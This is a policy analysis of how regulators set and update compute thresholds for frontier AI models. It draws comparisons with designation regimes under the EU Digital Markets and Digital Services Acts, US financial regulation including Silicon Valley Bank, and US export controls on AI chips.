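SB 1047 also required the agency to consider certain evidence, including the compute used for covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and others. The list did not include dangerous models below the threshold, which would be the best evidence that it was too high. The agency could still have learned about them from scientific literature, which the regulations had to reflect.

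Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The capability test that the Assembly had removed would have addressed part of that objection.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce risks from AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The enforcement decree sets that level at 10^26 operations, and the government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. California considered a similar power but did not enact it.

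A Korean decree normally goes through about 40 days of public comment, legal review and discussion in the State Council, the country's cabinet. The ministry responsible published the draft enforcement decree in November 2025, and it took effect with the Act just over two months later. Changing one number later could be as quick once the ministry had decided what it should be.

Article 75 of South Korea's constitution limits the Korean power by allowing presidential decrees on delegated matters only where a statute specifically defines the scope of the delegation. A decree setting a new compute figure easily meets this requirement, because the Act delegates exactly that. A decree that replaced training compute with benchmark scores or the computation used to run a system would be harder to defend. The Ministry of Science and ICT has also said that, besides meeting the compute threshold, a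 system must use the most advanced technology and threaten wide and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. These added conditions can exempt a system above 10^26 but cannot bring in one below it.

### Power to rewrite the technical conditions

Executive Order 14110 gave an agency more freedom than any of these measures. The Department of Commerce had to set the technical conditions under which developers had to report to the government, and update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until Commerce set those conditions, the order put the threshold at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

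Commerce could have replaced compute with other "technical conditions", such as benchmark scores, the kind of training data or the computation a model uses on each request. The order's broader definition of the models at issue would have guided that choice. It covered models that could evade human control, carry out powerful cyberattacks or help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons.

In September 2024, more than ten months after the executive order, Commerce proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can end a power created by executive order in a day, without the act of Congress needed to repeal a statutory power.

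The power to change the measure as well as the number has mattered before. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts how the Clinton administration repeatedly raised the number as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

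Maldonado wants Congress to give similar freedom for AI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, because a fixed compute threshold eventually covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones. CAISI would consult companies, write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly.

The proposal leaves the hardest parts to CAISI. Under a definition based only on capabilities, developers would not know before training which duties to prepare for, and CAISI would have to run or check the tests itself. Keeping a compute figure as a first filter would give developers some notice, but models below that figure would still need testing.

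The most detailed federal proposal so far, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, does not take up the idea. Maldonado notes that the draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a list of statutory definitions, followed by a section that makes CAISI permanent and has it write voluntary guidelines and standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also adds a revenue test for all frontier developers. That test would exempt a company with little revenue even if it trained a model above the threshold.

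The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. The annual recommendations in California, New York and Illinois would have little practical use during that time. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would be almost a hundred times larger by the time the states regained control of their thresholds.

### Power over individual models

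American law already lets agencies decide that a particular thing falls within a regulated category. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites the federal pesticide statute, whose definition of a pest includes any organism that "the Administrator declares to be a pest". Congress could likewise write an AI law that covers any model the Secretary of Commerce declares equivalent in capability to the leading models.

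Applying the law to one company could be faster than changing the threshold. The agency would usually issue an order, not a general rule, so it could skip the public comment period that a rule requires. The company would normally still get notice, a chance to respond and an appeal to a court. As in Europe, the agency would have to prove what the model can do.

The closest equivalent in the federal bills is an emergency power. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. This power goes further than European designation in one respect, because the Secretary could act against a model that never left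 the company. But it seems to apply only to models that already count as frontier models, so it would not help against a developer that stayed below the threshold.

South Korea's government can rule on individual systems in a different category. A company can ask the science ministry whether its AI is "high-impact", a label for systems used in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending. The label depends on how people use the system, not on how capable the underlying model is. The process also starts with a request from the company, which a developer trying to avoid regulation has no reason to make.

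*Legal Considerations* describes an approach that would put the burden on the developer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer needs permission to make a "new" chemical, meaning any chemical that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing ones. An AI law could likewise cover every model that regulators do not yet understand and exempt each one once they do. A developer would gain nothing by training with slightly less compute if the model's behavior was still unfamiliar. But thousands of small models are unfamiliar too, so the law would need another way to exclude them, and a compute threshold is the obvious candidate.

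### Limits on federal and state agencies

A federal agency updating a threshold would face four legal limits: notice-and-comment rulemaking, the nondelegation doctrine, the loss of *Chevron* deference and the major questions doctrine. These limits apply only to federal law, so they would have governed rules under Executive Order 14110 and would govern rules under a future act of Congress, but they do not bind agencies in California, New York or Illinois.

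States have their own rules for how agencies make regulations. California gives the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation and sends the final text to a separate office for legal review. New York allows 60 days for comment. State courts also stop agencies from taking over the legislature's role. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules because a health council had made policy choices that belonged to lawmakers. A New York office that tried to change the 10^26 threshold under its general power to implement the RAISE Act would probably lose for the same reason.

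California could still have given the Attorney General an express power to update the threshold. SB 1047 set out a purpose, the relevant evidence and the numbers to change, which is the kind of guidance California courts look for. No court had forbidden the power; lawmakers left it out of SB 53 because of political opposition.

### How long a federal update takes

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that the whole process takes from six months to more than four years. The table shows how far the technology would move in that time if, each year, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold and the compute needed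 for a given capability falls threefold.

| Time to issue a rule | Growth in the largest runs | Fall in compute needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, the fastest estimate | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.5 years, average at the Department of Transportation | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 3.5 years, average at the Food and Drug Administration | 210-fold | 47-fold |

Changing one number should take less time than making an average rule, as Van Arsdale and Frazier point out for minor changes to a definition. An agency can also skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause". In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted this justification from an agency that set weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because nobody could predict the market and the weather a month ahead. An AI agency could make the same argument after a sudden breakthrough but would struggle to make it for an expected yearly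 update.

Congress can remove most of the delay by setting a deadline, shortening the comment period or letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. It can also tie a statutory definition to an outside standard, including future editions, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*. Agencies have less freedom, because a federal regulation that adopts an outside standard has to name a particular version. If an agency set the threshold at one tenth of the largest run on a research institute's list, it would probably have to amend the rule whenever the institute revised the list.

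### What Congress may hand over

The nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from giving its legislative power to agencies. In practice, Congress satisfies the doctrine by including an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. It has accepted instructions as vague as to make regulation "generally fair and equitable".

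In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to keep its existing test for how much power Congress can give agencies. When the Institute for Law & AI published *Legal Considerations*, the Court had seemed likely to reconsider that test. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in the 2025 case, had argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

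The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, mainly for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount that telecommunications companies pay into it. The challengers argued that Congress had to cap that amount. The majority held that the statute didn't need a numerical limit because it gave the FCC enough guidance by describing what the fund should support and instructing the agency to raise a sufficient sum. The majority also let the FCC rely on a private company's financial projections, because the FCC still made the final decision.

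Under the ruling, Congress could let an agency update the threshold without setting a minimum and maximum FLOP figure, as long as it explained which models the threshold should catch. The agency could use compute estimates from an outside institute if it checked them and made the decision itself. If Congress copied SB 1047's instruction to cover models that "pose significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms", the delegation would almost certainly be upheld. An instruction only to update the threshold as needed would be more open to challenge, especially if the duties that applied above the threshold were heavy enough to affect the whole economy, because the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when an agency has more power.

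Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, because a president can instruct a department but cannot create legal powers that Congress has not granted. The act lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. If a company had refused to report, a court would have had to decide whether the act covered AI training runs.

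### Definitions after *Loper Bright*

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, established in 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency's reading only if its reasoning persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. A federal statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything over 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the definition stood. Today the court would decide for itself which motors Congress meant,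 and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning.

A federal AI law could face the same problem. Suppose Congress enacted the capability test from the May 2024 version of SB 1047 without giving any agency the power to set the equivalent compute figure. If an agency then announced that the figure for 2026 was 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a developer whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 could sue. The judge would have to decide how much compute a model needs in 2026 to match a 10^26 model from 2024, and estimates of that differ severalfold. The agency might win, but it could no longer count on the judge to defer to it.

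Congress can still let agencies define technical terms. The majority in *Loper Bright* expressly recognized that Congress may delegate the meaning of a particular term to an agency. When it does, a court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. Justice Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI, but *Legal Considerations* also concludes that Congress can still delegate definitions and says the dissent probably overstates the effect on AI. *Consumers' Research*, decided a year later, further strengthens the constitutional case for such delegation.

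The major questions doctrine is another reason for Congress to grant the power expressly. Under the doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". Van Arsdale and Frazier note that defining frontier AI could plausibly be such a matter. An agency with only a general power to implement an AI law would probably fail the test if it cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24, because the cut would bring many more companies under the law. The agency would have the authorization it needed if Congress had told it to update the threshold every year.

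Agencies therefore keep the powers that Congress expressly delegates, but only those powers. An agency with the power to set "the initial compute threshold", as in SB 1047, could change 10^26 to another number. It could not count the computation that a reasoning model uses to answer requests, however important that became. An agency with the power to set "technical conditions", as in Executive Order 14110, could count it, but its broader discretion would give opponents more grounds for a court challenge. Congress could reduce the conflict between flexibility and legal risk by naming several measures, such as training compute, computation in use and test results, and letting the agency choose among them and set the values.

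## What happened with designation powers over platforms and banks

The European Commission has apparently never designated an AI model below the compute threshold, and no American agency has the power to. But American financial regulators have been designating companies since 2013, and the Commission has been designating online platforms since 2023. The laws they apply also combine a numerical threshold with room for judgment, so these cases give some idea of how quickly a regulator acts and whether courts uphold its decisions.

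### A tablet system with too few users

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. As in the AI Act, a company that meets numerical thresholds is presumed to qualify. Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*, an online copy of the rules, lists these as annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users for the service. The company must meet the user thresholds three years in a row. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users.

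Under Article 3(8), the Commission must also designate a company that misses these numbers but meets all three requirements. The Commission must carry out a market investigation first, but it can choose whether to open one.

In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that iPadOS, its tablet operating system, fell short of the thresholds. It had more than enough business users but fewer than 45 million monthly end users, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023). The Commission opened an investigation on 5 September 2023, the same day it designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its App Store, iPhone operating system and Safari browser.

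The Commission designated Apple for iPadOS on 29 April 2024. Its announcement, *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act* (2024), reported that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users. The number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise, and both groups would have found it hard to leave. The Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), adds that iPadOS had been one of the EU's two leading tablet systems for more than ten years.

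The investigation took 237 days, well within the Commission's 12-month target. Apple then had six months to comply, so the duties took full effect almost 14 months after the investigation began. This case was easy because Apple had supplied the user counts itself and nobody could seriously doubt the market impact of a company that was already a gatekeeper. The Commission only had to add iPadOS to the list in its earlier decision. It would have none of these advantages when designating a little-known AI developer's first model.

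iPadOS fell below the threshold partly because the Commission counted it separately from the iPhone system. Apple wanted the same treatment for its App Store, which it said was really five stores for different devices. The Commission counted them as one. In July 2026 the General Court rejected Apple's challenge, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). The DMA also forbids companies to split a service in order to stay below the thresholds. The AI Act has no equally explicit ban, although the Commission's cumulative count of training compute stops developers from dividing one model's training into separate stages.

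The Commission has also used its discretion to exempt services above the thresholds. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, met them, but after a five-month investigation the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate Apple for it. Apple still challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage in court, but the court held that part of the case inadmissible, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026). Apple had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage during the investigation, whereas an AI model above 10^25 FLOP stays covered while its provider argues for an exemption.

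### Cloud services that do not fit the user count

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud computing services in the EU. Neither met the DMA's thresholds, probably because the thresholds suit consumer services better than services sold to businesses. If a bank rents servers from AWS, millions of the bank's customers may depend on AWS without having an account there. The AI Act's user criteria have the same weakness when applied to open models.

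The Commission looked at other evidence instead. In June 2026, after seven months, it took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their turnover, investment in capacity and the cost to customers of switching providers. It also cites their AI tools and partnerships, which had become decisive when customers chose a cloud provider. The Commission gathered evidence from business users and competitors, and the Dutch competition authority supplied part of the investigative team.

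The Commission had not made a final decision on either company by the end of November 2026. In October, The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to decide in November but might be late. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two people who expected a designation within weeks. By then the Commission had missed its 12-month target. If it designates the services in December, the companies will have until June 2027 to comply, 19 months after the investigations opened.

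AWS points to healthy competition in Europe, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growth of Google Cloud. Any AI developer could make the same complaint as Microsoft if the Commission designated its model and left a similar one alone, whereas a numerical threshold at least applies to every developer in the same way.

### ChatGPT and the definition of a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The European Commission cannot designate a smaller service, but it must update the threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5%, so that it stays at about a tenth of the population. This formula is hard to manipulate and has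 not yet required a change.

ChatGPT's search feature crossed the threshold in 2025. OpenAI reported that it averaged about 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March, just under the threshold, and later reported 120.4 million. In October 2025 the Commission confirmed that it was considering designation (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026). The question was whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. The DSA's definition covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites, and return results "in any format". ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, but it also answers many questions without searching.

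On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It treated ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By then, its declared number of users had risen to 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the compliance deadline.

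The Commission therefore took about ten months to classify a service that had nearly three times the required number of users. It had some warning that the question would arise. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that they had set out options for designating ChatGPT three years earlier.

The choice of category affected liability and scope as well as the timetable. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label would have brought protection from liability. Under the DSA, a service that stores its users' content is generally not liable for illegal material until it learns of it. Stan also notes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. A risk that arises in a long conversation without a web search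 may therefore fall outside the stricter duties.

Being classified as a search engine can also help a company. Search Engine Journal notes that, under a July 2026 decision, chatbots with search functions can gain access to Google's search data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine. A company might therefore argue that its chatbot is a search engine under one law but not under the other.

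The AI Act raises similar classification problems. The Commission may have to decide whether a model is still in research, or whether a new release is a separate model or a version of an old one. Lowering the compute threshold would not settle either question. The DSA designation also does not put any of the models behind ChatGPT in the AI Act's systemic-risk category, though 159.1 million users would be useful evidence of impact if the Commission wanted to designate one.

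### When a company calculates its own number

Stripchat, an adult video site, is a closer parallel to a developer that reports its training compute just below the threshold. Its owner, Technius, told the Commission in 2023 that the site had about 31 million monthly users in the EU. Technius had reached that figure by subtracting 49% from a larger one to exclude visitors who left after viewing one page. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission considered that the larger figure already excluded most of these visitors. It rejected the deduction and designated the site based on about 62 million users.

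Technius revised its method in 2024 and arrived at about 37 million, still below the threshold. In October 2026 the General Court upheld the designation anyway. The Commission had never issued a binding method for counting users, but the court held that it could reject a company's method as long as it gave adequate reasons. It also did not have to carry out a better analysis that Technius had failed to do. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that the Commission was entitled to rely on the information it had at the time. (PYMNTS correctly dates the designation to December 2023; Legal 500 puts it in September.)

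The ruling should help the Commission if it disputes a compute estimate. If a developer left out part of its training, the Commission could add those operations back and explain why. But it could correct Stripchat's figure only because it knew about the deduction. If a developer reports only a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can't tell whether it left anything out, so the Commission needs the parameter count, training tokens and chip-hours behind the total.

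The case took almost three years from designation to judgment. So did Meta's challenge to its gatekeeper designation. The General Court annulled that designation in June 2026, but only for Marketplace, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). A challenge in the EU courts does not normally suspend a decision, so a designated company has to comply while it waits. If an AI model were on the market for only a year, a judgment would come too late to relieve its developer of a wrongful designation. It would mainly affect how the Commission handled later models.

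### Four financial companies, then none

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted to supervise large financial companies that were not banks. The insurer AIG had needed a government rescue, and the federal agency responsible for supervising the whole group, the Office of Thrift Supervision, mainly oversaw savings banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a non-bank company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Each designation requires votes from two thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary.

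In 2012, the Council decided to look more closely at any company that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Unlike the AI Act's threshold, this filter created no presumption, so the Council still had to prove its case against even the largest company. It could also examine companies that didn't meet these criteria.

The Council designated AIG, Prudential Financial and General Electric's lending business, GE Capital, in 2013, and MetLife, then the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. All four were far above $50 billion, so these cases show little about how the Council would have treated a smaller company. The Council designated MetLife 17 months after the company entered the final stage of review.

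MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned its designation on two main grounds. She found that the Council had not followed its own guidance, which committed it to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Instead, it had assumed that MetLife was in distress and described what might follow, without estimating how much other institutions would lose. She also found that the Council had refused to consider what regulation would cost MetLife.

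The cost argument came from American case law and would matter less in Europe, where courts ask whether a measure is proportionate. The argument about guidance applies more directly, because EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it has not. If the AI Office promised to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before designating a model, a provider could challenge any designation made without one. The office would do better to promise tests it can carry out, such as comparing the model with leading models.

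The Council withdrew GE Capital's designation in June 2016, after the company sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing. Designation had helped achieve what Dodd-Frank intended, since the company became less dangerous in order to escape designation. An AI developer can escape duties tied to a compute threshold by training a model with slightly less compute but the same abilities, which doesn't reduce the risk.

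The remaining designations ended under the Trump administration. The Council released AIG in September 2017 and dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018. It released Prudential in October 2018, even though the company had grown since 2013. The Federal Reserve did not propose tailored standards for designated insurers until 2016 and never completed them, so the main rules meant for AIG and Prudential never applied while they were designated. The AI Act avoids this problem because its duties for designated models already exist.

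In 2019 the Council made designation harder by issuing guidance that required it to try to address risky activities across the industry first, and to weigh costs and benefits before designating an individual company. Janet Yellen, Treasury Secretary in the next administration, said the process could take six years. The Council removed those requirements in November 2023 but had designated no company under the revised guidance by the time she left office in January 2025. The Council's willingness to designate companies had changed under the same Dodd-Frank test.

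### Silicon Valley Bank and the higher threshold

Dodd-Frank also automatically applied stricter standards on capital, liquidity and stress testing (estimating a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis) to any banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion. It also let the Federal Reserve apply any of the stricter standards to a group with at least $100 billion if the Fed judged them appropriate to protect financial stability or the group's soundness.

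This is close to the proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European AI threshold to 10^26 FLOP and let the AI Office designate smaller models it is concerned about. In both cases, the regulator gets a higher threshold but takes on more responsibility for judging individual cases.

The Federal Reserve used its discretion mainly by writing a general rule, which sorted large banks into four categories in October 2019. Most banking groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets went into the least strict category. They faced the Federal Reserve's stress test every two years instead of every year. Unless they relied heavily on short-term funding from other institutions, they no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

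Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew quickly under these rules. Its parent company had $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, above the old threshold but below the new one. Assets reached $71 billion a year later and $211 billion by the end of 2021. The parent entered the Federal Reserve's lowest category in the first half of 2021, but because of the transition period its first stress test was not due until 2024. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

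In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. He blamed the bank's managers first. They had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, while relying on deposits above the federal insurance limit. He also found that the 2019 rule and a less assertive approach to supervision had contributed. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

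Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022 examiners rated its governance deficient. They were also preparing to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Federal Reserve never used its power to impose stricter standards on Silicon Valley Bank alone.

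Barr acknowledged that stricter rules might not have saved the bank. An earlier stress test might also have missed the danger, because the 2022 test assumed that interest rates would fall. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, criticized the review as the work of one board member whose colleagues had not reviewed it before publication. The liquidity estimate is the strongest evidence against the 2019 rule, because it does not depend on anyone's account of the supervisors' attitude.

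Two other large banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed that spring. Both had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but neither had a holding company, so the Federal Reserve's power over banking groups in that range did not cover them. The AI Office would face a similar limit if a dangerous model were officially still in research.

A regulator considering a higher AI threshold can learn the most from when each decision was made. The Federal Reserve decided in 2019 how to treat banks of this size, before Silicon Valley Bank had grown that large, and did not revisit the decision as the bank tripled in size. The AI Office could avoid this by deciding in advance what would trigger an examination of a model below the threshold, such as a test score close to those of the most capable models, and how soon the examination must start.

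### Applying these cases to AI models

The table compares how long the regulators took. The starting dates are not strictly comparable, because the Commission may have begun studying ChatGPT before it said so publicly.

| Case | Start | Decision | Time to decide | Time allowed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPadOS | September 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months | 6 months |
| AWS and Azure | November 2025 | None by the end of November 2026 | More than 12 months | 6 months |
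| ChatGPT | October 2025 | August 2026 | About 10 months | 4 months |
| MetLife | July 2013 | December 2014 | 17 months | The main standards never took effect |

These delays matter much less for a platform than for an AI model. In the earlier example, complying with the stricter duties cost a developer 10 over a model's life and gaming the threshold cost 3. Suppose a company faced the same costs for a service that lasts ten years, and its duties began 14 months after an investigation opened, as with iPadOS. If designation were certain, gaming would save the company only 1.2, less than the 3 it would cost. Designation would deter gaming as long as its probability was at least 79%.

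If a model were sold for only one year and the Commission designated it after 237 days, the developer would already have saved 6.5, more than twice the cost of gaming. The AI Act gives a newly designated model no extra months to comply, but that does not make up for the shorter commercial life. To designate the model within the three tenths of its life that the example allows, the Commission would have to decide in less than half the time it took over iPadOS, its easiest case.

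The number of companies is a smaller obstacle. The Commission named six gatekeepers in September 2023, and the financial council never supervised more than four companies at once. Epoch AI counted twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, which is still manageable. But the AI Act designates individual models, and those developers had 33 of them. When the Commission designated Apple for iPadOS, it could reuse its earlier findings about the company. It could not rely on earlier findings about a developer to designate a new model, because the test concerns the model's own capabilities and impact. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers, at least for duties that do not depend on what a particular model can do.

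Platform and bank regulators also get data from companies below their thresholds. Under the DSA, platforms and search engines other than small businesses must publish their user numbers at least every six months, which is how the Commission learned of ChatGPT's 120.4 million users. American banks file detailed accounts every quarter. By contrast, a developer whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP does not have to publish its training compute or notify the Commission. A duty to report every model above, for example, 10^24 FLOP would give the AI Office a list of models to test, but creating that duty would probably take new legislation.

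Even with better reporting, some thresholds would track risk less well than others. A platform with 44 million users can influence almost as many people as one with 46 million, so little harm is done if the Commission takes a year to designate it. Bank size was a poorer guide to risk because it did not show how quickly Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their money. Training compute has the same weakness, since a model just below the threshold may be years behind the frontier or level with it.

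## What happened when thresholds for AI chip exports were revised

Since October 2022, the United States has used numerical thresholds to limit exports of AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has revised these thresholds several times. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has redesigned its products to stay below them. BIS can also restrict a named product by letter, a power much like designation.

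### Fast chips with slower connections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. The bureau would normally refuse a license for China.

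Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. It had a 600 GB/s connection and performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16). The newer H100 was about three times as fast.

Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips without changing the processors. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with a 400 GB/s connection. In March 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800. Neither chip needed a license, because each met only one of the rule's two conditions. A slower connection hampers training, since thousands of chips have to share their results constantly, but engineers can reduce the traffic, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

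### Performance density

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 control with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the connection test, as the law firm summary Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* confirms. (One of the agency's replies to public comments states that it kept the test, but the text of the control contains none.) The figure of 4,800 stayed, with a clearer formula for total processing performance (TPP):

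TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations in the formula because it consists of a multiplication and an addition. The A800 can perform 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 now needed a license, and so did the H800, which has a TPP of about 15,800.

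A threshold on total processing performance (TPP) alone would have let buyers replace one large chip with several small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The A100 has an area of 826 mm² and a density of about 6.0. A chip with half the area and half the speed would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density. The revision covered such a chip because it applied to any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

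BIS created a middle band below these limits, including data-center chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. Exporters could sell these chips to China if they notified BIS first. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this a "gray zone" and notes that BIS could restrict such chips later. The AI Act has no equivalent for models just below its threshold.

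### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the middle band. Its density of about 2.9 was also below the 3.2 minimum for the band's other test. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a license or a notification. The press reported the chip's specifications in November 2023, within a month of the revision.

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it was much weaker for training. But its memory was faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350, and it had the same 900 GB/s connection. The 2023 rule did not measure memory speed or connection speed. When a model generates an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating, so the H20 was well suited to running trained models. The European threshold likewise does not count computation spent in use.

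Some buyers may have trained models on Nvidia's H20 chips. One group claimed that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. The group thought this very likely broke a separate rule on supercomputers, but the report cites no official finding.

### Letters to named companies

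On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer in China, according to Nvidia's filing, reproduced in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products* (2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS thus returned to a measure it had dropped in 2023. The restriction also applied to AMD's competing MI308 chip, according to Fortune (2025).

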